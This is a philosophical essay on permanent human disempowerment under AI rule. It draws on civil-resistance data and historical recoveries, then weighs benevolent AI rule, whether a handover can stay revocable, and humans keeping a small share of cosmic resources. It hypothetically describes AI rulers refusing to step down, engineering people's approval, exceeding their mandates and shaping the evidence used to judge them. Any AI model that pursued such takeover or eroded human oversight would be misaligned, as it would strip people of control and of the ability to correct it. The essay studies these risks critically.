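*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, mostly attempts to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. It found that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded, meaning that they achieved their stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome.

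They argue that nonviolent campaigns attract more people and make repression more likely to backfire. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled the chance of success, and open support from a foreign state more than tripled it. International sanctions made no clear difference. Defections occurred in about 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones, although the effect of nonviolence on defections was not statistically significant.

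Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the data to 628 campaigns up to 2019. Of the 565 that had ended, about 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones succeeded, but since 2010 the rates have been less than 34% and 8%. Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements themselves, which became smaller and relied too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes. At their peaks, nonviolent campaigns involved an average of 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010.

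*Updating Nonviolent Campaigns*, which introduced a corrected version of the data, dates the decline in the success of nonviolent campaigns to 2001. Harvard's Ash Center reports on its *Nonviolent Action Lab* page that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. Thaler (2026), in *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment*, points out that governments now have more powerful tools for surveillance and repression than at almost any time in history.

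Other researchers dispute the large advantage for nonviolence. Dworschak's *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (2023) reproduced the results of Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book but found them highly sensitive to missing campaigns and to the choice of variables. Crabtree and Holbein's *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (2026) found misreported results and concluded that the data provide no clear basis for a substantial advantage, though they don't show that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists an August 2026 paper with Stephan titled "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong".

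For the question of AI rule, why violence or nonviolence works at all matters more than which works better. The finding about defections is therefore more relevant, but it comes from the same kind of data and may also be fragile. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents successful movements, because regimes crush some movements before anyone records them.

They also counted campaigns still under way in 2006 as failures, including West Papua's resistance to Indonesia, which began in 1964. By that rule, a researcher in 1900 would have counted Poland's struggle for independence as a failure. Data on campaigns that last a few years are a poor guide to what can happen over a century.

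### Which sources of leverage would survive

**Labour.** Spartan citizens could train for war because helots grew their food, and losing Messenia and its helots weakened Sparta permanently. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed their people's work, taxes and military service. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments that needed educated workers invested in schools, and both countries became democracies about two generations later. Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in an interview, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." If AI systems and robots did all the essential work, their rulers would lose nothing from a general strike.

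**Soldiers and officials sometimes changed sides.** Serbian security forces refused to shoot at demonstrators in 2000, and Haiti's generals turned against the French army they had been serving in. AI rulers wouldn't need human soldiers or officials. People could try to persuade or hack the AI systems that replaced them, but those systems, unlike human soldiers, would have no relatives among the demonstrators to make them reluctant to shoot.

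A large population can overwhelm its rulers, hide rebels, and replace those who die. Sparta's position weakened as its ruling class of citizens shrank. Around 400 BC, only about forty people in a marketplace crowd of 4,000 were full citizens. AI rulers could increase their numbers by running more copies of themselves.

Duvenaud expects that people without jobs would have far more time to protest, and that governments would restrict their freedom in response. Governments now have to let people move around because they need them at work. Wiblin saw a tension in people losing political power just as they became better able to cause trouble, and Duvenaud agreed that this ability would prompt the crackdown. Protesting in large numbers could therefore help people most while AI systems are still taking over their jobs. Once rulers had reliable surveillance and enough robots, a bigger crowd would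 make much less difference.

**War or decline among the rulers.** War has often given subjugated people bargaining power. When Thebes invaded, Sparta offered freedom to helots who would fight in its defense, and more than 6,000 volunteered. In 1916 Germany and Austria-Hungary promised to create a Polish kingdom, partly because they wanted Polish recruits. AI powers at war could build soldiers more easily than recruit humans, but humans could still benefit if those powers destroyed one another, as Poles did when the German, Austro-Hungarian and Russian empires collapsed.

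**Outside allies.** The Theban army helped the Messenians, and the British navy helped the Haitians, though Britain wanted to defeat France and cared little about freeing slaves. If AI systems ruled the whole world, no free country would be left to send an army or shelter exiles. A rival AI power might help, but only if the AI rulers were in conflict.

**Learning the rulers' techniques.** Toussaint Louverture, who led the former slaves of Saint-Domingue for much of the revolution, combined European military training with guerrilla tactics. Indian lawyers used British legal ideas against British rule. These leaders could master everything their rulers knew because both sides had the same kind of brain. People might learn a great deal from AI rulers and use whatever AI tools the rulers allowed, but study alone wouldn't let them think as fast or as well as a superintelligence.

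**Moral change among the rulers.** France's revolutionary government extended the abolition of slavery to all its colonies in 1794, partly because it believed in equal rights, but Napoleon reversed this eight years later. Moral arguments tend to work better when rulers have something to lose by ignoring them. Gandhi's campaigns appealed to British consciences while making India harder to govern. Stephan and Chenoweth note that resistance may have less leverage when language, religion or culture separates the two sides, and humans and AI rulers could be further apart than any two human societies. But AI systems trained on human writing would already know the arguments for freedom, and might find some of them convincing even if humans had no power.

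The table assumes that AI systems rule the whole world, have enough robots to manage without people, and are far more capable than humans.

| Source of leverage | Where it helped | Under AI rule | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Haiti, India | Removed | Machines do all the essential work |
| Soldiers and officials changing sides | Haiti, India | Removed | AI systems staff the army and the state |
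| Numbers | Messenia, Haiti, India | Weakened | Rulers can copy themselves and watch everyone |
| War or decline among the rulers | All four | Weakened | Rulers might fight but wouldn't need human recruits |
| Outside allies | Messenia, Haiti, Poland | Removed | No free country remains |
| Learning the rulers' techniques | Haiti, India | Weakened | Humans can't match the rulers' abilities |
| Moral change among the rulers | Haiti for a time, India | Intact | It depends on the rulers' aims, not on human strength |

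"Intact" means only that AI rule wouldn't by itself prevent moral change. Rulers that had permanently fixed their own aims, in the ways described in the previous section, would no longer be open to such change.

### Did every recovery depend on being needed?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even history's most abhorrent systems relied on people, so people kept some influence, and the systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. On a pessimistic reading of history, every recovery of power depended on rulers needing the people they ruled, and AI would permanently end that need.

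Each of these peoples recovered because its rulers needed it, because outsiders weakened those rulers, or both. The rulers' need explains Haiti and India well, but it is not enough to explain Messenia and Poland. Sparta needed its helots for centuries without having to free them, until a foreign army broke its hold. The three empires that ruled Poland drafted Poles into their armies, but those empires fell mainly because they had exhausted themselves fighting a much larger war. People under global AI rule might be unable to recover in either way, because they might be useless to their rulers and have no outsiders to turn to.

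One reason for optimism is that AI rulers, like past rulers, might have weaknesses that nobody can see from outside, such as disagreements among themselves or doubts about whether they should be in charge. Chenoweth notes that many regimes, such as Omar al-Bashir's government in Sudan, which fell in 2019, seem immovable until a movement topples them, and observers then decide that they were weak all along. Thaler adds that youth-led protests have recently brought down governments in Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Nepal and Madagascar despite modern surveillance.

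The main problem with this optimism is that the hidden weakness in those regimes was often their human staff. A police officer might despise a dictator for years and act on it only when the streets filled with protesters. An AI regime would have a similar weakness if it failed to align some of its own systems. But a police officer who changes sides usually has a life among the protesters, while an AI system that rebelled might have no interest in giving humans power. Humans would need a system that was both disloyal to the regime and friendly to humans.

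The pessimistic reading is more convincing once AI rule is secure, and the optimistic one before then. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while power stations still needed human engineers and armies still needed human soldiers, people would keep most of the leverage that worked in the past. However, they would have to use it before they lost it, and probably before life under AI became obviously bad.

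### Limits of the comparison

These peoples were weak when their recoveries began, but not as weak as humans would be if AI systems controlled every factory and weapon. Helots lived in families and kept whatever was left of the harvest after paying their masters. Russian-ruled Poland had its own army until the defeat of 1831. Regaining sovereignty didn't always give ordinary people much influence. Haiti's first ruler after independence, for example, soon made himself emperor.

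The rulers and the ruled also belonged to one species, so they had similar intelligence, needed the same food and could fall ill. Yellow fever helped Haiti only because the French soldiers had much less immunity than the people they were fighting. Rulers and ruled could understand one another's fear and grief, which made moral appeals easier. No earlier regime covered the whole world, so exiles always had somewhere else to go and a rival army could always come from outside.

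History is also far too short to show whether the recovery rate under AI rule would fall below the 50% threshold of about 1.6 in a billion per year. The four successful peoples spent a total of about 770 years under foreign rule, or about 190 years per recovery. That rate is far too high because it counts only successes. Adding 20 hypothetical peoples who each spent 300 years under foreign rule and never recovered would lower it to about 1 in 1,700 per year, still more than 300,000 times the threshold.

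If AI rule were as fragile as the empires in this calculation, it would almost certainly end early enough to leave nearly all of humanity's future intact. Anyone who expects it to be permanent therefore has to show that AI rulers would be vastly harder to remove than any human rulers have been, and the failure of many past peoples to recover isn't enough evidence of that. The loss of human labour, human soldiers and outside allies is a good reason to expect a much lower recovery rate, but nothing in history indicates how much lower.

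## Whether benevolent AI rule counts as disempowerment

Benevolent AI rule is a future in which AI systems govern everything, understand what humans value, and provide it. People live long, healthy lives, and nobody goes hungry or fights in a war. If most people want more forests or fewer building rules, the rulers notice and make the change. AI systems with only a slight concern for humans might also keep them comfortable, but benevolent rulers would run the whole future for what humans value.

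How much power people have lost depends on how AI rule began, whether they can end it, and where their approval comes from:

- **Revocable handover**: humans chose AI rule and can take power back.
- **Irrevocable handover**: humans chose AI rule and can't take power back.
- **Welcome rule**: humans never chose AI rule and can't end it, but they approve of it.
- **Engineered approval**: humans approve of AI rule only because the rulers shaped their wishes.

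A visitor might not be able to tell these apart, since the people in all four could be healthy, content and glad to have AI rulers. It helps to ask what would happen if people wanted their power back and the rulers thought this was a mistake. Rulers who stepped down anyway would be like a company manager whom the owners can dismiss. The owners might leave every decision to the manager for decades and still control the company. Rulers who refused to step down, even for the people's own good, would have left humans with no lasting influence. People's wishes might still affect what happened, but only while the rulers chose to listen.

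By this test, an irrevocable handover of power to AI is disempowerment, and so is AI rule that people welcome, but a revocable handover isn't. If AI rulers engineered people's approval, nobody would ask for power back because nobody would want it.

### The case that it is no catastrophe

Most definitions of existential catastrophe depend on how much value the future loses. Under benevolent AI rule it would lose little, because the AI would provide what humans value, except perhaps self-government. On Greaves's test, losing self-government alone would be an existential catastrophe only if self-government made up more than half of the future's expected value.

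If people valued self-government more than anything they might lose by it, AI rulers who understood this and were fully benevolent would hand power back. Rulers who understood what people value could therefore keep power only if people cared more about other things, or if the rulers were less benevolent than they seemed.

Benevolent AI rule isn't an AI takeover in Christiano's sense, even if nobody voted for it, because the rulers share human values. But an irrevocable handover of power that people came to regret might be one of the "unwise commitments" he counts among the other permanent mistakes humanity could make.

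Nesov goes further in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. He assumes that if humanity has a future at all, it will be under superintelligent governance, whether AI systems seize power or humans completely succeed in aligning them. He wants a superintelligence to serve the interests of weaker beings rather than obey them, because he considers their intentions too unreliable to follow. Such rule need not be coercive, since leaving people alone can be one of the superintelligence's aims. By "permanent disempowerment" he mainly means that humanity gets only a sliver of the universe's resources, so in his view AI governance does not in itself make a future bad.

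If Nesov is right, AI rule doesn't distinguish good futures from bad ones, because AIs govern in all of them. But his assumption holds only if somebody builds a superintelligence and nobody limits what it does. People could instead refuse to build one or delay it for a very long time, and Nesov himself argues against the usual objections to a lasting pause.

### A kind master is still a master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even this outcome would be a disaster, because people would still be pets even if their owners were kind.

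Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom. According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they see them. A party with this power dominates others even if it never uses it. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's image of a building with open doors, where people are free only if there is also "no doorkeeper" who could shut a door on them with little difficulty or penalty.

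On this account, a ruler's kindness doesn't make its subjects free. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human power to override AI systems, quotes Pettit's distinction between people who escape interference because the powerful happen to like them and people who are more or less invulnerable to it. People under benevolent AI rule would be in the first group, since only the rulers' goodwill would protect them from interference.

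An AI system might ask people what they want and then carry it out, like a civil service. Sparrow sees some merit in this idea, but he thinks citizens also need to be able to stop a government whose reasons don't convince them. Their ultimate check is to overthrow it, and a superintelligence could defeat any attempt. He argues that even a superintelligence that would never want to harm people would dominate them, because it could harm them if it did want to. People would be free only if its design made it impossible for it ever to want to harm them, and he doubts that anyone could build such a system. There is little difference here between a system that never will want to harm people and one that never could, and Sparrow admits that the case pushes republican ideas of freedom to their limits.

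Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies by applying Sparrow's reasoning to God. A perfectly good, all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. By Sparrow's standard, anyone who values freedom should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. Anyone who would like God to exist, believer or not, has to reject some part of the argument. Luck suggests rejecting the assumption that people should want as much freedom as possible. On this view, they should want to be free, but not so free that nobody could dominate them for the right reasons.

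Luck imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every alien civilisation that has superintelligence or is close to having it. A friendly AI that could never act against human interests would let the attack go ahead, while one that could, and so dominates humans, would stop it. The second future is clearly better. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would make adequate care and intimacy impossible.

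These examples show that freedom isn't all that matters, but they don't support AI systems governing everything. The AI in Luck's story could stop one atrocity and otherwise leave humans to run their own affairs. Parents' power also normally ends when their children grow up, while permanent AI rule would treat humans as children forever. Luck acknowledges important differences between the two cases and isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

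Pettit's theory gives a good reason to call benevolent AI rule disempowerment, but a much weaker one to call it an existential catastrophe. Sparrow writes of slavery and disaster without saying how much of the future's value the loss of freedom would destroy. Pettit says domination comes in degrees. Someone could believe that benevolent AI rule would leave people seriously unfree and still prefer it to a free world with wars and incurable diseases.

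### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Even someone who cares only about how well the future goes has a reason to want humans in control, because control lets people correct their rulers, who might sincerely try to serve human values and get them wrong. If an AI system had taken power in 1700 and faithfully served the values of the day, it might have made slavery permanent. A more thoughtful system might have worked out what people would come to value after long reflection, but nobody in 1700 could have checked its answer. People's contentment is also weak evidence that their rulers are right, because in what Ord calls a "desired dystopia", most people want a system that has destroyed nearly everything of value.

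The value of humans being able to take power back depends on whether they or their AI rulers are more likely to make mistakes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rulers have misunderstood what matters, which would make the future worth 0 instead of 100. If humans would notice and repair half of such mistakes, being able to take power back adds 2.5 to the future's expected value. But humans might also depose good rulers and then ruin the future themselves. If the chance of this is 1%, the ability also subtracts about 0.95, so it is still worth having. If the chance that the rulers are wrong is only 0.5%, the ability adds just 0.25 and subtracts almost 1, so the future would probably go better without it.

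This argument for human control therefore gets weaker as AI rulers become more reliable, but Sparrow's does not, because the rulers would dominate people even if they never made a mistake.

People would have difficulty finding out how reliable AI rulers are. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligence that has a limited role in government and sincerely tries to do its job. People might reasonably follow an expert whose reasoning they can't understand if they can judge the expert's record. But a superintelligence could influence the statistics people use to judge it, and it might be the only one able to tell whether those statistics measure what people care about. Rost adds that knowing more than other people doesn't in itself give anyone the right to rule them.

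Engineered approval makes a ruler's record harder still to judge, because the ruler has changed the people judging it. One test is whether the ruler's methods would have won approval for a bad ruler too. Showing parents accurate figures on child deaths would do little for a regime under which more children died, but editing people's brains or surrounding them with flattering news could make any regime popular. The line between genuine and engineered approval is blurred, though, since schools and entertainment shape what people want in every society. AI systems that ran both for several generations would affect what people wanted even if the systems tried not to, so genuine approval of their rule might gradually become engineered.

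### What a valid choice would require

Carlsmith takes a middle position. He thinks that some AI systems may have fair claims to political rights. Sharing power with them may turn out to be the right path, in his view, especially if they are conscious and cooperative, but humans should choose it deliberately, understanding what they are doing and why. *The Veto Variable* notes that the argument from domination may also apply to human control of AI systems. If humans can override an AI system at any time and for any reason, they have arbitrary power over it. If domination can wrong AI systems, this power is objectionable for the same reason as AI rule over humans.

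Full knowledge is a demanding standard. Carlsmith himself wrote in 2021 that people had very little idea how to tell which AI systems deserve what kind of moral concern. Without knowing that, nobody can say whether a handover would give power to beings with rights or to machines that feel nothing.

People would also need advice from someone without a stake in the result. If only AI systems understood the proposal, and those systems stood to gain power from it, voters couldn't check the advice they got. Voters would also need to be able to refuse. A country that hands its government to AI to avoid falling behind rivals that have already done so is choosing under pressure. The gradual displacement that Kulveit and colleagues describe would probably fail this test, even if people had approved every step.

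If 60% of 8 billion people voted for an irrevocable handover to AI, the more than 3 billion who voted against it would live under rulers they had rejected. Unlike the losers of an ordinary election, they could not hope to win the next one.

Later generations would have even more reason to complain. The 8 billion people making the choice would be fewer than one in a million of the 10¹⁶ who might live on Earth in the future. Parents and legislators make lasting choices for people not yet born, but later generations can usually repeal a law. Courts in most countries would refuse to enforce a contract in which someone willingly sold themselves into slavery. An irrevocable handover would be worse in one respect, because it would bind people who never agreed to it.

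A supporter could reply that refusing a handover also decides for later generations. They might have lived much better under AI rule, or they might never live at all if free humans destroy themselves. This is a strong reply if self-destruction is likely and AI rule is the only way to prevent it. Otherwise, refusing leaves the next generation a choice that an irrevocable handover would take away. Waiting a century would lose about one part in 50 million of the reachable universe, by Ord's estimate. The greater loss would be to people who died in the meantime from diseases that AI rulers could have cured.

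One generation probably cannot validly choose an irrevocable handover for all the others. A handover that later generations could reverse needs much less justification.

### Whether a handover can stay revocable

Rost tests an arrangement designed to be revocable. A constitution limits the superintelligence to certain tasks, human institutions can suspend or dissolve its role, and the arrangement ends unless people regularly renew it.

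The Roman Republic did something similar in that it could appoint a dictator for up to six months in an emergency. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus resolved a military crisis within sixteen days and immediately resigned. Rost argues that such arrangements worked because the dictator was not overwhelmingly more capable than everyone else, belonged to a community that expected him to give power back, and would have suffered for keeping it. A superintelligence might face none of these constraints.

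A legal right to override the rulers is worth little if people can't use it. A superintelligence that can resist will step down only if it is willing to. Sparrow would presumably say that even if it is willing, it still dominates people, much like a doorkeeper who has promised to leave when asked. By the less strict test of whether it would step down, people may still be in charge. But whether they have been disempowered then depends on the AI system's motives, which they may be unable to check.

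People could also lose the power to revoke an AI's rule without ever deciding to give that power up. Rost describes how legislatures that see a superintelligence do one job well might give it more, each time by a proper vote. In a pandemic or financial crash, it might act outside its mandate, and people might approve afterwards because it succeeded. After several generations, few humans might know how to run a hospital or a power grid. Taking power back would then be so dangerous that hardly anyone would vote for it, even though the constitution still allowed it.

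Rost suggests having several AI systems check one another and limiting them to areas where people can judge the results. People could also keep enough trained staff to run essential services themselves, as some armies still teach navigation without satellites. These safeguards would make AI rule less efficient, so people would face constant pressure to drop them, especially if the AI rulers had never given anyone cause for complaint.

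### Do most people have any influence to lose?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in November 2025 that nearly everyone is already disempowered, and always has been. A typical person has no noticeable effect on the economy, on culture or on which technologies scientists develop. One vote almost never decides an election, and the winner may break campaign promises anyway. Yet most people are reasonably happy and find meaning in their families, work and hobbies. Millidge asks why they should care whether the officials in an unresponsive bureaucracy are human or AI, and thinks AI officials might even serve them better. Aristocrats' descendants have lost most of their families' political power, but they have modern medicine and probably live much better than their ancestors.

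Millidge accepts that losing control would be very bad from the point of view of a unified humanity, but argues plausibly that it would make little difference to individuals. However, voters who each have almost no influence still choose their government together, and under AI rule they would lose that collective power too.

People also benefit from collective control that they never personally exercise. A government that fears losing the next election has a reason to prevent food shortages, which also protects people who don't vote. Permanent disempowerment would remove that protection from everyone. The loss might make no difference to daily life until something went wrong. Under benevolent AI rule, perhaps nothing ever would, but people's safety would depend entirely on the character of their rulers.

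Millidge's stronger point is that humanity has little control over its direction even collectively. Governments often seem helpless against global trends, and today's values differ greatly from those of a thousand years ago, though nobody planned the change. If this is right, humans have less to lose than the word "disempowerment" suggests. But weak control can still matter. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut the use of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and an international campaign eradicated smallpox. Humans don't control their direction often or well, but they have sometimes done so when the stakes were high, and they would lose that ability under irrevocable AI rule.

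### Refusing to surrender control

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, rejected handing control to AI. They wrote that they would rather have no superintelligence than one that takes control of the future away from humanity, and that every leading AI laboratory should make the same commitment. Earlier that month, Altman had said control could pass to AI by accident or by design. He and Brockman agreed that handing it over would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

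Altman and Brockman's statement appears to rule out an irrevocable handover even to benevolent rulers. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Someone who cared only about how much value the future holds would have little reason to worry about a perfectly aligned system, unless they doubted that anyone could know it was perfectly aligned. Altman and Brockman treat human control as worth preserving whether or not AI is perfectly aligned.

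*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and laboratories would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what AI models do. Such limits are a more promising way to keep a handover revocable than a legal right to revoke it alone, because people's ability to override an AI system depends on how far it surpasses them.

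A revocable handover might be compatible with this commitment, since people who can take power back haven't surrendered it. It is less clear what should happen if humanity chose an irrevocable handover deliberately and with full knowledge, as Carlsmith describes. OpenAI's post leaves it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and society might choose to be ruled by AI. As Constantin points out, the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Without an outside check, each laboratory would have to judge for itself whether building its system would surrender human control.

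## Whether keeping a small share of cosmic resources is still a catastrophe

Under benevolent AI rule, humans would not govern anything, but they might get almost everything they value. Humans could instead end up governing themselves in a small part of the universe while AI systems took the rest. They might keep the Earth, a star system or the whole Milky Way for good, and live long, happy lives there. It isn't obvious that this would be a catastrophe, though AI systems might not leave humans even that much.

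### How much there is to divide

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how many galaxies self-copying probes from our solar system could reach before the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of reach. The probes could get to about 4.13 billion galaxies at 99% of the speed of light, 762 million at 80%, and 116 million at 50%. These probes coast, so they gradually slow down relative to the galaxies they pass. Ord notes that coasting can cut the reachable distance by as much as half, so probes that kept regaining their speed might reach up to eight times as many galaxies.

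*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025, partly written with Fin Moorhouse) uses a figure of 20 billion galaxies, compared with Armstrong and Sandberg's 4 billion. Some of the difference comes from speed. Light leaving now could reach galaxies 16.5 billion light years away, while the fastest probes could reach about 13.3 billion, so the volume of space within light's reach is nearly twice as large. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how the sources count galaxies, since Armstrong and Sandberg include only bright ones. With 4 billion galaxies, the Milky Way is 2.5 parts in ten billion of the total.

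Bostrom estimates that 10¹⁶ lives are possible on Earth and 10⁵² in the accessible universe. The second number is 10³⁶ times the first, partly because space is large and partly because he assumes that future people will be digital minds running on computers. His estimate for biological humans is 10³⁴ years of life, or about 10³² lives of a hundred years, so digital minds account for a factor of 10²⁰.

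If humans kept one galaxy and could run digital minds there, it could support about 2.5 × 10⁴² of the 10⁵² lives, assuming these are divided equally among galaxies. That is vastly more than the Earth could ever support. On these figures, a ban on digital minds would reduce the number of possible lives by far more than the loss of every galaxy but one. How much humans lose therefore depends on both the size of their share and what the AI systems let them do with it.

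### Two ways to calculate the loss

The simplest assumption is that value rises in proportion to resources, so a civilisation with twice as many galaxies can be twice as good. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, implies roughly this. If the AI systems do nothing valuable with the rest, humans who keep one galaxy keep 0.000000025% of the possible value, which counts as an existential catastrophe at any threshold anyone has proposed.

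Free humans might have wasted most of the universe too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a surviving civilisation to achieve only about 5% to 10% of the value of the best feasible future. But one perfectly used galaxy would have only 5 billionths of the value of a future that achieves 5%.

The alternative is that value levels off. Many people feel that a second galaxy full of happy people would add less than the first, and a billionth galaxy almost nothing. A simple formula for this is:

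V = X / (X + K)

V is the share of the highest possible value that humans achieve, from 0 to 1. X is the amount of resources they have, measured in star systems, and K is the amount at which V is 1/2. If K is one star system, nine star systems give a V of 9/10, and a galaxy of 100 billion gives 0.99999999999.

The table shows the share of the cosmic endowment's value that humans would keep, assuming each galaxy has 100 billion star systems. The figure for the Earth is based on the sunlight it receives, about half a billionth of the Sun's output.

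| What humans keep | Proportional value | K = one galaxy | K = one star system | K = the Earth's sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth | 1 part in 10³⁰ | 1 part in 2 × 10²⁰ | 1 part in 2 billion | 50% |
| One star system | 1 part in 4 × 10²⁰ | 1 part in 100 billion | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| One galaxy | 1 part in 4 billion | 50% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Whether keeping a small share of cosmic resources is still a catastrophe depends almost entirely on K. If the AI systems create nothing of value, the outcome counts as a catastrophe under Greaves's test at the 50% threshold when humans get less than K, and at the 90% threshold when they get less than a ninth of K. If K is much larger than the whole cosmic endowment, value is again almost proportional to resources.

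K represents a moral judgement about how much is enough, so no experiment could measure it. Even setting K at one star system implies that humans who keep only the Earth have lost nearly everything. Someone who thinks a flourishing Earth would have most of the value that matters needs a much smaller K.

### What people would lack on a small share

Nesov calls humans permanently disempowered if they have only a tiny share of the universe, however good their lives are. He reasons in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that keeping humans comfortable would take almost none of a superintelligence's resources, but AI systems can't use any matter that humans keep.

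A limited supply of matter restricts how much computing people can do, so they can't grow into minds as powerful as the strongest AI systems. It also restricts how long they can last, because a civilisation with a small stock of resources will eventually have to shrink or end after the stars burn out. Nesov's "future of humanity" includes minds that develop out of present civilisation but are no longer biological. These limits would matter much more to such minds than to someone who hopes for a healthy century on Earth.

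The argument about growth is weaker if humans keep a whole galaxy. Nesov notes that signals would take years to travel between the parts of a mind spread across several stars, and that only so much matter fits around one star. If 8 billion people shared the Milky Way, each could have about 12 star systems. They would then face much the same physical limits on growth as the AI systems, at least until the population rose.

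Distant galaxies might not extend anyone's life much either. Ord puts the Milky Way in a group of 55 galaxies that the expansion of the universe will eventually isolate from all the others. If humans kept all 55, they would have only about one in 70 million of the reachable galaxies, but they would have every galaxy they could stay in contact with indefinitely. Most of the others would have supported additional people elsewhere. Nesov's concern about individual lives is therefore strongest if humans keep only the Earth, because if they keep a galaxy, the main loss is of people who will never exist.

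The word "disempowered" also seems to fit less well if humans securely govern a galaxy. Iceland has about 0.005% of the world's population and little influence over world affairs, but Icelanders govern themselves and few people would call them disempowered. Nesov could reply that Iceland never had a chance to control the rest of the world, whereas humanity currently has no known rival for billions of galaxies and would create one by building superintelligence.

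He therefore thinks that people who debate how fast to develop AI are using the wrong timescale. AI systems might give humans a small share within 10 years, but humans could get far more by waiting, perhaps for 1,000 years. At Ord's rate, that delay would put about one part in 5 million of the universe out of reach, while ending up with one galaxy would lose all but one part in 4 billion.

The usual objection is that humanity might destroy itself while it waits. Nesov answers that humans would create almost all the risks in that period, and that a humanity able to enforce a pause on AI could probably manage those risks too. This is only partly convincing, because governments might be able to monitor a few huge data centres but fail to stop a small group from releasing an engineered virus.

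### Common-sense utopia

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future called "Common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy. They can live on Earth or elsewhere and do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, and the Earth is a natural paradise. Animals and digital beings suffer very little.

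This description does not require humans to control other galaxies. A human reserve could match most of it, although the scientific progress it includes might not be possible if AI rulers restricted technology. *Beyond Existential Risk* accepts that, by common-sense standards, such a future seems to have at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible one.

It supports this with a choice between a guaranteed Common-sense utopia and a gamble that has a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. By common-sense standards, no future is good enough to justify the gamble. But if value is proportional to resources, a 0.1% chance of a perfect civilisation across 4 billion galaxies is worth as much as a guaranteed one across 4 million. The gamble would then be far better than a guaranteed utopia in one galaxy, let alone on one planet.

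People thinking about their own lives have even more reason to believe that value levels off as resources grow. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a humorous essay, says that even if a few rich people own everything after AI arrives, the reader's worst case is owning a terraformed moon in a billionaire's galaxy. The essay is about human oligarchs, who might be more generous than AI rulers, but it's hard to see what one person with a pleasant moon would gain from a million more. The case for value rising in proportion to resources depends on caring about the additional people who could live on the other moons.

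*Beyond Existential Risk* ultimately argues against relying on a limit to value. One objection is that distant alien civilisations may already have created a great deal of value. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity could then add only a little near the top of the curve. The curve is almost straight over such a small range, so each galaxy humanity used would add about as much value as the last. One galaxy would again be worth about one four-billionth of what humanity could contribute.

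A supporter could apply the limit only to the difference humanity makes, since it seems absurd that the importance of our future should depend on aliens nobody will ever meet. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this version can favour an option that makes the universe no more likely to reach any level of value, and less likely to reach some.

If goodness has a limit, badness also seems to need a matching one, which is much harder to accept because ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad, however many there already are. But suppose goodness is limited to roughly what one star system can provide, while badness is unlimited. *Beyond Existential Risk* counts about 10²² accessible star systems, so humanity's survival would be bad in expectation if there were more than about a 1 in 10²² chance that someone would fill them all with suffering. Few people who find Common-sense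 utopia attractive would accept that conclusion.

These objections show that the intuition is difficult to turn into a consistent theory, but it could still be right. A separate weakness is that people are bad at responding to very large numbers, so a galaxy of happy lives may feel much like a planet of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that most plausible moral views make a near-best future hard to reach, but they admit that this doesn't seem intuitively obvious.

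### Maxipok and a divided universe

Bostrom presents maxipok, his principle of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, as a rule of thumb. He thinks it is useful because altruism is scarce and shouldn't go to less effective projects.

According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, the rule works only if the dichotomous view is right and nothing people do can produce a future between the nearly worthless cluster and the extremely good one. In that case, people could do little to improve a future within its cluster, and almost all the benefit of any action would come from making the good cluster more likely.

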